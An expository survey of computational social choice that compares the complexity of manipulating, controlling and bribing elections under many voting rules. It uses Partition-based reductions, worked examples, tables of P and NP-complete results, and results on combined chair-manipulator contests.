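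| Rule | Example with four candidates | Weighted manipulation | Weighted control by adding or deleting voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and its equivalents | (1, 0, 0, 0) | P | P |
| t-approval with t of at least 2, including veto | (1, 1, 0, 0) | NP-complete | P |
| Three or more distinct values, including Borda | (3, 2, 1, 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Among scoring rules, the separation goes in only one direction. Every rule that is hard to control by adding or deleting voters is also hard to manipulate, because a list with three distinct values always has α₂ greater than αₘ.

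A 2012 thesis by Lin showed that weighted control by adding or deleting voters is still in P under veto when the number of candidates is unlimited, so the separation under veto does not depend on having few candidates. Under 2-approval with unlimited candidates, control by adding voters remains in P, but control by deleting voters is NP-complete even if every voter has weight 1 or 2. The proof reduces from exact cover by 3-sets. Faliszewski and colleagues also give approximation algorithms for the hard cases of t-approval.

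### Condorcet's rule: easy to manipulate, hard to control

Only a rule outside the scoring rules can separate the two attacks in the other direction. Under Condorcet's rule, the manipulators still only have to rank p first when votes are weighted.

For the chair, adding voters is NP-complete with three candidates. Given numbers with sum 2K, the election has these voters:

- One registered voter of weight 1 ranks p > a > b.
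- One registered voter of weight 2K ranks b > p > a.
- For each number there is an unregistered voter with twice that number as weight, who ranks a > p > b.

The chair may add as many voters as there are numbers. Suppose the added voters have total weight 2L. Candidate p has 2L + 1 votes against b's 2K, so p beats b only if L is at least K. Against a, p has 2K + 1 votes to a's 2L, so p beats a only if L is at most K. So p is the Condorcet winner exactly when L equals K, and the chair must again solve Partition.

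For the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2, the registered voters have weights 1 and 8, and the unregistered voters have weights 6, 2, 4 and 4. The chair needs a total of exactly 8.

| Weights added | p against b | p against a | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1–8 | 9–0 | b |
| 6 | 7–8 | 9–6 | b |
| 6 and 2 | 9–8 | 9–8 | p |
| 4 and 4 | 9–8 | 9–8 | p |
| 6 and 4 | 11–8 | 9–10 | a |
| all four | 17–8 | 9–16 | a |

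Because the numbers are doubled, the total weight of the added voters is always even. The voter of weight 1 therefore prevents any tie, and there is a Condorcet winner whichever voters the chair adds. The reduction thus proves that control by adding voters is NP-hard under every rule that elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever one exists, including maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and every version of Copeland's rule. The same election with all voters registered proves that control by deleting voters is NP-hard under these rules too.

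Organisations may not want to use Condorcet's rule, because it often elects nobody. Schulze's rule always elects somebody, and organisations do use it. Weighted manipulation under Schulze's rule is in P (see the previous section), but control by adding voters is hard, even with three candidates.

### Llull's rule and the value of a tie

Faliszewski and colleagues cite Llull's rule, the version of Copeland's rule that gives a full point for a tie, as an example of a rule that always has a winner. With three candidates, weighted control by adding or deleting voters is NP-complete for Llull's rule because the rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

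*Copeland Voting* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2008) gives the algorithm for manipulation. All the manipulators rank p first, which settles p's score. If p has 2 points, p wins. If p has none, p loses to both rivals and cannot win. If p has exactly 1 point, one rival, a, beats p. Since a already has a point and must not get another, the other rival, b, has to beat a, so the manipulators do best if they all vote p > b > a. If that does not make p a winner, no other ballots will.

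A small change to the rule makes manipulation hard. Suppose a tie is worth nothing and p must win alone. Let two registered voters of weight K rank a > p > b and b > a > p, and let the manipulators' weights sum to 2K. When all the manipulators put p first, p ties with a and beats b, for 1 point. Without the manipulators, the contest between a and b is tied at K–K. If either candidate won it, that candidate would also have 1 point and p would not win alone, so the manipulators must split their weight equally between a and b.

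*Copeland Voting* gives the complexity of weighted manipulation with three candidates for every possible value of a tie:

| Value of a tie | p may tie for first | p must win alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| between 0 and 1 point | NP-complete | P |
| 1 point (Llull) | P | P |

Weighted control by adding voters is NP-complete in all six cases, since the reduction from Partition never produces a tie for first place. Whether the two attacks differ in complexity under Copeland's rule therefore depends on details that a summary would probably leave out. With half a point for a tie, they differ if p must win alone but not if p may share the victory.

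For Llull's rule, the separation extends to at least four candidates, by a theorem in *Weighted Manipulation for Four-Candidate Llull Is Easy* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2012). The case of five or more candidates was still open in 2015, according to *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*.

### What each attacker has to balance

In all the proofs above that start from Partition, the attacker must get a total weight exactly right. Faliszewski and colleagues explain informally that manipulators must do this if their best plan requires them to cast different ballots, and the chair must do it if the available ballots help p against one rival and hurt p against another.

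One ballot from the pool and one choice by a manipulator, both of weight w, are enough to compare the four main rules:

| Rule | The chair adds a > p > b | A manipulator casts p > a > b instead of p > b > a |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | p falls w behind a and gains nothing on b | no difference |
| Veto | p gains w on b and keeps level with a | the veto falls on b instead of a |
| Borda | p gains w on b and loses w to a | a gets w points that b would have had |
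| Condorcet | p gains w on b and loses w to a | no difference to p's contests |

Under plurality, neither the manipulators nor the chair faces a balancing problem. Both face one under Borda, only the manipulators do under veto, and only the chair does under Condorcet's rule.

The order of the candidates below p can matter without making manipulation hard, as long as all the manipulators can use the same order. Conitzer and colleagues show that this is the case under maximin with three candidates. Suppose the manipulators all rank p first and p wins. At least one rival, say a, must do no better against p than against the other rival, b, because if a and b both did better against p than against each other, one of them would have a higher score than p. Candidate a's score is then the number of votes a gets against p, which the manipulators cannot lower any further. They may as well all vote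 p > a > b, which does not raise a's score and can only lower b's. They therefore need to check only two plans, all voting p > a > b or all voting p > b > a. This makes manipulation easy under maximin with three candidates, while control by adding voters is NP-hard.

With four candidates the separation under maximin disappears, because the manipulators can no longer all cast the same ballot. In the proof, the registered votes make a do worst against c, b worst against a, and c worst against b. Candidate c's score is already so close to p's that no manipulator can rank c above b. Every manipulator must then rank a above c or b above a, since a ballot with c above a and a above b would also have c above b. Each ballot therefore raises the score of a or of b. If p is to win, each of these two can gain at most half of the coalition's weight, so the manipulators must split their weight evenly,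 which is the Partition problem.

An attacker who only wants to stop a candidate usually doesn't have to balance votes among the rivals. Under every scoring rule, a chair can consider the rivals one at a time, as under approval voting without weights. Manipulators under veto, Borda, Copeland and maximin can do the same, putting one rival first and the unwanted candidate last. All these destructive problems are in P with weights, and the manipulation problems are in P for any number of candidates.

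The single transferable vote is an exception, even with three candidates. Conitzer and colleagues give an election in which the manipulators want to stop candidate h, who is certain to win if h survives the first round. To eliminate h in that round, the manipulators must give both a and b more first-place weight than h. Voters of total weight 6K rank a first, another 6K rank b first, and 8K − 1 rank h first. The manipulators' weights are all even and total 4K, so a and b each need exactly half of that total.

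## Which links between the attacks hold for many rules or for all?

Unless P = NP, some voting rules make manipulation easy and control hard, while others do the reverse, so the difficulty of one attack can't be inferred from the other for all rules. Some weaker links hold for every rule, and the most useful ones involve bribery. A briber chooses voters, as the chair does, and writes their ballots, as manipulators do.

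### Manipulation and bribery

Suppose a briber can pay for at most two ballots in an election with 100 voters. For each of the 4,950 pairs of voters, the briber can treat the two as manipulators with blank ballots and check whether they could make p win. The bribery can succeed if and only if at least one pair could make p win.

Faliszewski and colleagues prove that, for every voting rule and every fixed limit k, with or without weights, if manipulation by up to k voters is in P, then bribery of up to k voters is too. The number of groups of k voters grows no faster than the k-th power of the number of voters, so an algorithm can test every group in polynomial time. For example, the greedy procedure for a single manipulator also gives a fast method for bribing one voter under plurality or Borda. The reduction is looser than those in earlier sections because it turns one bribery instance into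 many manipulation instances.

This method fails when k is part of the input. With 100 voters and a limit of 50, there are about 10^29 groups to try. Unless P = NP, no cleverer reduction can fill the gap for all rules, because under approval voting manipulation is in P and bribery is NP-complete. The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, with 3t elements and m subsets, where m is at least t. It builds this election:

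- The candidates are p and the 3t elements.
- For each subset, one voter approves exactly the three elements in it.
- For each element that belongs to ℓ of the subsets, m − ℓ + 1 voters approve only that element.
- Another m − t voters approve only p.
- The briber may bribe at most t voters.

Each element starts with m + 1 approvals, and p starts with m − t. If t subsets form an exact cover, the briber pays the matching voters to approve only p. Then p gains t approvals and each element loses one, so they all tie with m.

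For the other direction, t bribes can raise p to at most m approvals, so each of the 3t elements must lose at least one. Since no voter approves more than three elements, the briber must take three approvals from each of t voters, without taking two from the same element. Only the voters who stand for subsets approve three elements, so the subsets of the bribed voters form an exact cover.

For t = 2, with the elements 1 to 6 and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, the election has 19 voters, each element has four approvals, and p has one.

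| Voters who now approve only p | Approvals for p | Elements that keep four approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 3 | none | everybody ties |
| {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} | 3 | 6 | p loses |
| {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5} | 3 | 2 and 3 | p loses |

The problem is hard because each bribe changes several candidates' totals at once. Faliszewski and colleagues also consider a briber who pays separately for each approval added to or removed from a ballot. That problem is in P. The briber tries every possible number of new approvals for p and, for each number, counts how many approvals the stronger rivals must lose. The cost of weakening one rival does not depend on the others. In the example, three new approvals for p are enough, because they bring p level with all six elements.

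In the opposite direction, manipulation is a special case of bribery with prices under every rule. If each manipulator has a price of 0, every other voter has a price of 1 and the budget is 0, the briber can rewrite only the manipulators' ballots. The prices are essential, because under the three-ballot rule manipulation is NP-complete but bribery without prices is easy.

For scoring rules with weighted votes, Faliszewski and colleagues reduce manipulation to bribery without using prices. They start from a restricted form of manipulation in which each manipulator's vote weighs at least twice as much as any nonmanipulator's. In the bribery instance, all the manipulators rank p last, and the briber may bribe as many voters as there are manipulators. Let first place be worth α₁ points and last place 0. Bribing an ordinary voter of weight w improves p's margin over any rival by at most 2α₁w,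 since p gains at most α₁ points per unit of weight and the rival loses at most α₁. Moving p from last to first place on a manipulator's ballot improves the margin by at least 2α₁w, because the manipulator's vote weighs at least 2w. The briber therefore never does worse by bribing the manipulators.

These links and a separate proof for plurality classify bribery under every scoring rule with a fixed list of points:

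| Rule | Weighted manipulation | Weighted bribery | Weighted bribery with prices | Bribery with prices, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All places worth the same | P | P | P | P |
| Plurality and its equivalents | P | P | NP-complete | P |
| All others | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |

Because the number of candidates is fixed, prices without weights do not make bribery computationally hard. The briber only has to decide how many voters with each ranking to bribe, always starting with the cheapest, and how many new ballots of each kind to write. Weights are different because they affect the candidates' point totals, while prices affect only the briber's spending.

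### Scoring rules without weights

Bribing k voters amounts to deleting k ballots and filling in k new ones, so bribery combines control by deleting voters with manipulation. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, by Edith Hemaspaandra and Henning Schnoor, studies all three attacks under pure scoring rules. A scoring rule is pure if each additional candidate inserts one number into its list of points and leaves the others unchanged. Borda and t-approval are pure, and so is the Dowdall rule used in Nauru's parliamentary elections, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. A rule that used veto for three candidates and plurality for four would not be pure, since inserting a number into (1, 1, 0) cannot produce (1, 0, 0, 0).

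Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that manipulation is in P under every scoring rule that uses at most a fixed number of different point values, however many candidates stand. The result covers t-approval, which uses two values, but not Borda, which uses as many values as there are candidates.

A greedy method is not enough to prove this. Suppose a candidate loses 3 points for each last place, 2 for each second-to-last place, and none for any other place. Two manipulators want p to win, and rivals a, b and c lead p by 4, 3 and 3 points. The manipulators can succeed only if both put a second to last, one puts b last, and the other puts c last, so a greedy method that puts the strongest rival last fails.

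Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm chooses how many manipulators will rank each rival last and how many will rank that rival second to last, instead of building the ballots one at a time. It fills in a table, rival by rival, to find numbers that work. The two numbers for a rival can't add up to more than the number of manipulators. Hall's marriage theorem, which says when everyone in a group can have a different partner from their own list, then guarantees that ballots with these numbers exist. More point values require more numbers for each rival, so the method is fast only if the number of values has a fixed limit.

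No complete classification of manipulation exists. *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* (2011) completed one for a more general problem, in which some voters have filled in only part of their ballots, and proposed manipulation as a problem for future research. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that for some rules manipulation is neither in P nor NP-complete. Their method solves manipulation in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly more than polynomial, if the rule's values are small and their number grows slowly enough. Manipulation under such a rule is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because every problem in NP would then have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

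Voter control does have a complete classification. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, proved that control by adding voters is in P under the following rules and their equivalents, and NP-complete under every other pure scoring rule:

- 3-approval
- veto, and 2-veto, under which each voter votes against two candidates
- every rule that gives points only to the top two places, such as plurality, 2-approval and (2, 1, 0, ..., 0)
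- (2, 1, ..., 1, 0)

The last rule, (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), is the only one whose easiness depends on the exact values and not just on their order. Control by adding voters is NP-complete under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), which orders its values the same way. Subtracting 1 from every entry turns (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) into (1, 0, ..., 0, −1), so adding a ballot moves one point from the candidate it ranks last to the candidate it ranks first. The chair has to route single points between candidates, which fast network-flow algorithms can do. Under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), a ballot gives its first candidate twice as much as it takes from its last, so it no longer just moves a point.

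Deleting a ballot under one rule changes the scores in the same way as adding the reversed ballot under the dual rule, whose list is the original list with its signs changed and its order reversed. For example, the dual of 3-approval is 3-veto. Since adding voters is easy under 3-approval, deleting voters is easy under 3-veto. Likewise, for each of the other rules under which adding voters is easy, deleting voters is easy under the dual.

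Hardness is more difficult to transfer. A chair who adds voters cannot remove the registered ballots, so a reduction can use them to set the starting scores. A chair who deletes voters can remove them, so Hemaspaandra and Schnoor had to design ballots that the chair gains nothing by deleting. Take the rule (1, 0, ..., 0, −2) and a ballot that ranks c first and a dummy candidate d₁ last, where d₁ starts level with p. If the chair deletes this ballot, d₁ gains two points on p, and the chair can correct this only by deleting two ballots that rank d₁ first. Both of those ballots rank a second dummy, d₂, last. Since d₂ also starts level with p and now gains four points, the chair must delete four more ballots, and so on. If the chair can delete at most 100 ballots, seven steps are enough to exceed the limit, since 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 64 = 127.

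With such constructions, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that control by deleting voters is easy only under the duals of the rules that make adding voters easy. They also proved that bribery is easy under exactly the same rules as deleting voters. This is surprising, because the best bribery is not always the best deletion followed by the best manipulation. In their example, last place costs 3 points and second-to-last place costs 1, and the briber may bribe one voter. Seven voters rank these candidates at the bottom:

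| Second to last | Last | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| p | a | 1 |
| p | b | 1 |
| p | c | 1 |
| e | f | 2 |
| f | e | 2 |

Candidates p, a, b and c have −3 points each, e and f have −8, and d, whom nobody ranks in the bottom two, leads with 0. The briber should choose a voter who ranks only e and f at the bottom, and have that voter put d last, so that p, a, b, c and d all tie on −3. Bribing someone who ranks p near the bottom seems more natural, but if that voter ranks a last, p rises to −2 and a rises to 0. Both a and d would then have to go last, and a ballot has only one last place.

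Bribery is also more sensitive to changes in the problem than control by deleting voters. Under the scoring rule (0, ..., 0, −1, −2), bribery is in P when every voter accepts bribes, but it becomes NP-complete if some voters refuse all bribes. Protecting some voters from deletion does not change the complexity of control by deleting voters under any pure scoring rule.

The results for some of the rules are:

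| Rule | Manipulation | Adding voters | Deleting voters, and bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2-approval, veto, 2-veto | P | P | P |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | P | P | P |
| 3-approval, (2, 1, 0, ..., 0) | P | P | NP-complete |
| 3-veto, (2, ..., 2, 1, 0) | P | NP-complete | P |
| 4-approval, 4-veto, (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

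Every pure scoring rule under which control by adding or deleting voters is easy is equivalent to one with at most three different score values, so manipulation is in P under all of them. Therefore, unless P = NP, no pure scoring rule combines hard manipulation with easy control by adding or deleting voters. The reverse combination, easy manipulation with hard control, is common and already occurs under 4-approval. With weighted votes and a fixed number of candidates, scoring rules separate the two attacks only by making manipulation hard and control easy, as veto does. A designer who knows only that a scoring rule is easy to manipulate and hard to control therefore also needs to know whether votes have weights and how many candidates may stand.

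Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's reduction from manipulation to control by deleting voters relies on this classification and does not turn a coalition's choices into a chair's choices. If manipulation is in P, the reduction solves the instance and outputs a fixed control instance with the same answer. Otherwise, control is NP-complete, so every problem in NP, including manipulation, reduces to it.

The proof that deletion is hard helps explain why the two attacks are linked. Suppose that, for some number of candidates, third place is worth more than fourth-to-last place. Then either the top three places stand out above a long run of lower places, or the bottom four stand out below a long run of higher ones. This makes the rule enough like 3-approval or 4-veto that the choice of ballots can encode a puzzle about triples. A pure rule without this property has at most six different values, two at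 the top, one in the middle and three at the bottom, and is therefore easy to manipulate. So any pure scoring rule that is hard to manipulate has more than six values, which makes voter control hard too.

### Comparing types of control as sets

A reduction compares how difficult two problems are. Two types of control collapse if they have exactly the same yes-instances, a comparison that makes sense only if they take the same kind of input. The 44 standard types combine eleven kinds of change to an election with two goals for the chair, making p win or making p lose, and two ways to treat a tie for first place, as winning or not. Five of the eleven kinds add or delete voters or candidates, with adding candidates counted twice, once with a limit on the number added and once without. The other six partition the voters, or partition the candidates in one of two ways, with tied first-round winners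 either advancing or dropping out.

The 44 types form 946 pairs, but Carleton and colleagues found that only 322 pairs have matching inputs:

| Type of control | Input, besides the candidates, the ballots and p | Types | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any number of candidates | spoilers | 4 | 6 |
| Adding a limited number of candidates | spoilers, a limit | 4 | 6 |
| Adding voters | unregistered ballots, a limit | 4 | 6 |
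| Deleting candidates or voters | a limit | 8 | 28 |
| Partition of candidates or voters | nothing | 24 | 276 |

Manipulation belongs to none of these groups, because its input includes manipulators with blank ballots.

Seven pairs of control types collapse under every voting rule, meaning that one type of attack can succeed exactly when the other can. Hemaspaandra and colleagues noticed the first two pairs in 2012 while studying whether a chair who can tell that an attack is possible can also find it. In all seven pairs, the chair partitions the candidates to stop candidate p from winning. Both groups of candidates hold a first round in a run-off partition, while in the other kind only one group does and the rest go straight to the final.

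Suppose that tied winners advance and the chair wants to keep p from winning, even as a tied winner. If a partition succeeds, p loses some round. The chair could instead have put that round's candidates into one group and had that group hold a first round, which p would also have lost. This works for both kinds of partition, so either kind can succeed exactly when there is a set of candidates, including p, in which p does not win.

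For example, suppose that three voters rank p > a > b, two rank a > p > b and two rank b > a > p under plurality. Candidate p wins with three first places. But if p and a form one group, a beats p 4–3 in the first round, whatever happens to b.

If tied winners drop out, the chair needs a set of candidates in which p is not the only winner. Then p drops out in the first round and does not win the election at all, so it makes no difference whether the chair wants to keep p from winning or only from winning alone. Four types of control are the same problem, which gives six of the pairs that collapse under every rule. The case in which tied winners advance gives the seventh. Carleton and colleagues proved that there are no others.

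Two problems with the same yes-instances can differ in how hard it is to find a solution. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but finding it may not be. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, showed that the two problems do not differ in this way in any of the collapses known at the time. For instance, if a chair has a successful run-off partition, the chair can find the round in which p loses with at most three counts, and the candidates in that round form the group needed for the other kind of partition.

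Some rules have collapses beyond the seven universal pairs. Carleton and colleagues found 14 more pairs under approval voting, one under veto and none under plurality. In 2026, Chavrimootoo and colleagues examined normalized range voting, Copeland's rule, Llull's rule, Schulze's rule, ranked pairs, Bucklin and fallback voting. They report 64 new collapses, 55 under ranked pairs and nine under Schulze's rule, along with the 1,901 new separations. Under normalized range voting, Bucklin and fallback voting, only the seven universal pairs collapse.

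Ranked pairs has so many collapses largely because, with a fixed order for breaking ties between pairwise victories, it never elects more than one candidate. Keeping p from winning is then the same as keeping p from winning alone. For adding and deleting voters or candidates, Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that the two conventions for tied winners give the same problem if and only if the rule never elects more than one candidate. If some election has two winners, the answer for that election when the chair is allowed no changes depends on the convention.

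Their theorem that constructive and destructive control always differ also has a short proof. Consider an election with one voter and p as the only candidate, where the chair has nothing to add and a limit of zero. The chair can do nothing, so the voting rule alone determines whether p wins. If p wins, the answer is yes for the constructive problem and no for the destructive one. If p does not win, the answers are reversed. The same argument covers partition, because with one candidate p wins the final exactly if p wins the original election. This argument settles 172 of the 322 pairs under every voting rule.

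Another of their theorems covers every rule that always elects a candidate alone if more than half the voters rank that candidate first. Suppose two voters rank a > b, and the chair wants b to win and may make one deletion. Deleting candidate a works, but deleting a voter does not. Now suppose two voters rank a > b > c > d, one ranks d > a > b > c, and the chair may make two deletions to help d. Deleting the first two voters works, but after any two candidate deletions, d still faces a rival whom two of the three voters rank first. So under every such rule, the set of instances where deleting voters works neither contains nor is contained in the set where deleting candidates works.

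A set separation is not evidence of a complexity separation. The elections in the last paragraph separate deleting voters from deleting candidates under both plurality and ranked pairs. Under plurality, the two problems also differ in complexity, since the first is in P and the second is NP-complete. Under ranked pairs, both are NP-complete, so each reduces to the other although they are different sets. A set separation needs only one election on which the answers differ. Unlike a complexity separation, it does not depend on P ≠ NP.

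### When a condition on the rule makes control impossible

Some conditions on a voting rule, such as unique-WARP, determine the complexity of several types of control at once. Under unique-WARP, a candidate who is the only winner remains the only winner after any rivals leave.

Suppose a rule meets this condition and p is the only winner. Deleting rivals cannot stop p from winning alone. Partitioning the candidates cannot do so either, because p is the only winner of any first round that p takes part in and then of the final. The rule is therefore immune to these attacks. It is also immune to adding spoilers to make p the only winner, because if p won alone with the spoilers in the race, p would also have won alone without them. This condition accounts for most of the immunities of Condorcet's rule and approval voting.

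When a voting rule is immune to a type of control, the chair's problem is easy to decide. If the chair wants to keep p from winning alone by deleting or partitioning candidates, an immune rule allows this only when p is not already the only winner. The chair can then leave the election as it is, so counting the votes once decides the problem. Several of these types of control also collapse under such a rule, because the yes-instances of each are exactly the elections in which p is not already the only winner.

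The name unique-WARP, which refers to the weak axiom of revealed preference, comes from a misreading. In their 1992 paper on control, Bartholdi and colleagues wrote an ambiguous sentence that mentioned both the weak axiom and Property α, a condition Herman Chernoff had published in 1954. Later authors took that sentence to define the weak axiom. Property α requires that a winner among some set of candidates, tied or not, also wins in every smaller set that includes them. The weak axiom instead requires that if x wins and y loses in some set, then y never wins in a set that includes x. In the paper on search problems, Carleton and colleagues recommended the name Unique-α instead.

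Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that, if every election has a winner, the weak axiom is equivalent to Property α combined with a further condition. When a rule may elect nobody, the weak axiom alone does not guarantee immunity. For example, a rule that elects the alphabetically first candidate if at least three stand, and nobody otherwise, satisfies the weak axiom, because no candidate ever wins against one who comes earlier in the alphabet. But it violates Property α and Unique-α, because a wins against b and c but not against b alone. A chair can therefore stop a from winning by deleting c.

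Even meeting Unique-α does not determine how hard a rule is to manipulate. Condorcet's rule meets the condition and is easy to manipulate. Manipulation is NP-complete for the three-ballot rule, which also meets the condition because either everybody or nobody wins under it, so no candidate can be the only winner against a rival.

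## What happens when control and manipulation are combined?

The problems so far involved a single, unopposed attacker using one kind of attack. In real elections, the chair may have allies or opponents among the voters. Fitzsimmons and colleagues imagine a university department that is hiring. The chair splits the faculty into two committees, one to judge the candidates' teaching and one to judge their research, and also dictates how the members of one research group vote. In another department, such a group might instead vote to thwart the chair.

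### Allies and opponents

To restate control by adding voters with manipulators present, let some voters, registered or unregistered, have blank ballots. As before, the chair may add at most k unregistered voters and wants p to win. There are three versions of the problem:

- **Allied:** can the chair choose the added voters and also fill in the manipulators' ballots so that p wins?
- **Chair first:** can the chair choose the added voters so that p wins however the manipulators then vote?
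- **Manipulators first:** however the manipulators vote, can the chair then choose added voters so that p wins?

In the two competitive versions, the manipulators want p to lose. A choice of voters that works against every possible set of ballots also works against the ballots actually cast, so a chair who can succeed by moving first can also succeed by moving second. The converse is false, as the Borda election below shows.

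A manipulator who supports the chair's preferred candidate can sometimes hurt that candidate's chances. Faliszewski and colleagues cite an election under Copeland's rule in which the chair has to delete a friendly manipulator to make the preferred candidate, p, win.

### Which hardness carries over

Ordinary control is the special case with no manipulators, so it reduces to all three versions. A rule that resists a type of control still resists it when manipulators are present, whichever side they are on.

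If manipulation is hard, combining it with control by adding or deleting candidates or voters is also hard, because the chair's limit can be set to zero so that only the manipulators can act. Under maximin, for example, a chair who can only delete candidates has an easy problem, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the chair also has two or more manipulators. This argument does not work for control by partition, which has no limit to set to zero.

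In the competitive versions, the chair and the manipulators have opposite goals. If the limit is zero, a chair who wants p to win succeeds exactly when the manipulators cannot stop p. Destructive manipulation therefore reduces to constructive control against manipulators, with the yes and no answers swapped. Constructive manipulation reduces to destructive control against manipulators in the same way.

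The swap matters because stopping a candidate is usually easier than electing one. Under veto and Borda, destructive manipulation is in P, so it does not by itself make the problem hard for a chair who wants p to win against hostile manipulators. Under the single transferable vote with weighted ballots, stopping a candidate is NP-complete, and helping that candidate against the manipulators is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

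### How hard a contest can be

The polynomial hierarchy starts with NP and coNP, and each higher level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all", like an extra move in a game. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues place the combined problems in this hierarchy for every rule whose winners are quick to compute:

| Version | Form of the question | Upper bound |
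|---|---|---|
| Allied | is there a joint plan that works? | NP |
| Chair first | is there a choice that beats every reply? | NP^NP (second level) |
| Manipulators first | does every set of ballots have an answer? | coNP^NP (second level) |
| Manipulators first, partition, new ballots in the final, tied winners advance | does every set of first-round ballots have a partition that beats every set of final ballots? | coNP^NP^NP (third level) |

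If tied winners drop out instead, the bound in the last row falls to the second level. For partition of voters, this is because at most two candidates reach the final. Ten manipulators, for example, can then divide their votes in only eleven ways, and a computer can check them all.

Deleting voters is easier than the table suggests when the chair moves first, because the chair can delete the manipulators. If a winning plan deletes an ordinary voter v and keeps a manipulator m, then p wins whatever m does, even if m casts v's ballot. Deleting m and keeping v would therefore also work, so the chair only needs to consider two kinds of plan. One deletes only manipulators, and checking whether the remaining ones can stop p is a coNP question. The other deletes all the manipulators and then some ordinary voters, and deciding whether such a plan can make p win is an NP question. Earlier versions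 of the paper wrongly classified this problem as complete for the second level, and the 2017 version corrects the error.

Some rules attain the bounds. For adding candidates with the chair moving first, Fitzsimmons and colleagues use a rule under which either every candidate wins or none does, and none does unless there is exactly one voter. The alphabetically first candidate's name encodes a formula with an even number of variables. The last bits of the other candidates' names set the first half of the variables. The voter sets the second half by ranking each of those other candidates above or below the first one. Every candidate wins if these values make the formula true.

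In the reduction, p's name encodes the formula, the only voter is a manipulator, and the spoilers come in pairs whose names end in 0 and 1. The chair sets half of the variables by choosing spoilers, and the manipulator then sets the rest. Suppose the formula has two variables and is true when exactly one of them is true. If the chair adds the spoiler ending in 1, the manipulator ranks it above p, which makes both variables true. If the chair adds the one ending in 0, the manipulator ranks it below p, which makes both false. The chair loses either way, although an allied manipulator would make p win. If the formula is "x₁ or x₂", the chair adds the spoiler ending in 1 and wins whatever the manipulator does. Deciding whether the chair can win for a given formula is NP^NP-complete.

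The level of a problem also affects which software an attacker should try. Fitzsimmons and colleagues note that satisfiability solvers may work very well on NP-complete problems but are unlikely to help with problems at the second level. For second-level control problems, researchers have instead used answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

### Plurality, approval and Condorcet's rule

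Under these three rules, every type of control in P without manipulators, such as adding voters under plurality or deleting candidates under the other two, stays in P in all three versions. The theorem assumes that manipulators cast the same ballots in both rounds of a partition.

The proofs for adding and deleting voters are short. Under plurality, allies all vote for p and opponents all vote for p's strongest rival, so the chair can run the usual algorithm as if the manipulators were ordinary voters.

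Partition takes more care, because voting for p can be a mistake. Suppose that the chair wants p to win under plurality, tied winners drop out, and the two groups are as follows:

- one voter who ranks p first
- 100 voters who rank a first, 101 who rank b first, and one allied manipulator

If the manipulator votes for p, b wins the second group and then beats p in the final. If the manipulator votes for a, a and b tie and drop out, and p wins. The chair can also make p win when the manipulator votes for p, by moving the manipulator and one of b's supporters to the first group. Then p wins the first group 2–1, while a and b tie 100–100 in the second. Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that such a rearrangement always exists, so the chair can assume that all allies vote for p and only has to search for the partition.

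Under Condorcet's rule, the order of the candidates below p does not matter in ordinary manipulation, but it can matter when the chair partitions the candidates. Suppose three voters rank a > b > p, a > p > b and b > a > p, and the chair has one ally. By the condition related to the weak axiom, the chair need only consider putting p alone in one group. If the ally votes p > a > b, a beats b 3–1 and then beats p 3–1 in the final. If the ally votes p > b > a, a and b tie 2–2, so neither advances and p wins. With more rivals, the allies may have to create a cycle among the rivals, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues show how to find suitable ballots in polynomial time.

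### Veto and Borda with weighted votes

With three candidates and weighted votes, constructive manipulation is NP-complete under both rules, while voter control is easy under veto and NP-complete under Borda. Adding manipulators to control by adding voters gives these results:

| Rule | Allied | Chair first | Manipulators first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | NP-complete | P | P |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

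The results for deleting voters are the same, except that for Borda with the manipulators first Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove only NP-hardness.

Under veto, manipulators allied with the chair may have to divide their vetoes exactly between p's two rivals, which makes the chair's planning problem hard. The problem stays easy when the manipulators oppose the chair, because they all veto p, and the chair can count those vetoes and run the fast control algorithm.

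Under Borda, a chair who moves first has to guard against only two replies, in which all the manipulators vote a > b > p or all vote b > a > p. Checking both takes little time, so the problem stays in NP. If the manipulators move first, they don't know whether the chair's added voter will help a or b, so they may need to make both equally strong.

Let the manipulators' weights sum to 2K. They are the only registered voters, and the pool holds two voters of weight 3K − 1, who rank p > a > b and p > b > a. The chair may add one of them. For the weights 3, 1, 2 and 2, K is 4 and each pool voter has weight 11. The manipulators can split into two groups of total weight 4, one ranking a first and the other b first, with all of them ranking p last. Then a and b have 12 points each. Whichever voter the chair adds, p gets 22 points and one rival rises to 23, so p loses.

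The weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 also sum to 8 but do not split evenly. If the manipulators split them as evenly as they can, one rival has 11 points and the other 13. The chair then adds the voter who ranks the weaker rival second, which brings that rival to 22 points, tied with p, so p is a winner. The manipulators can therefore stop the chair exactly when their weights split into equal halves, which makes the chair's problem coNP-hard.

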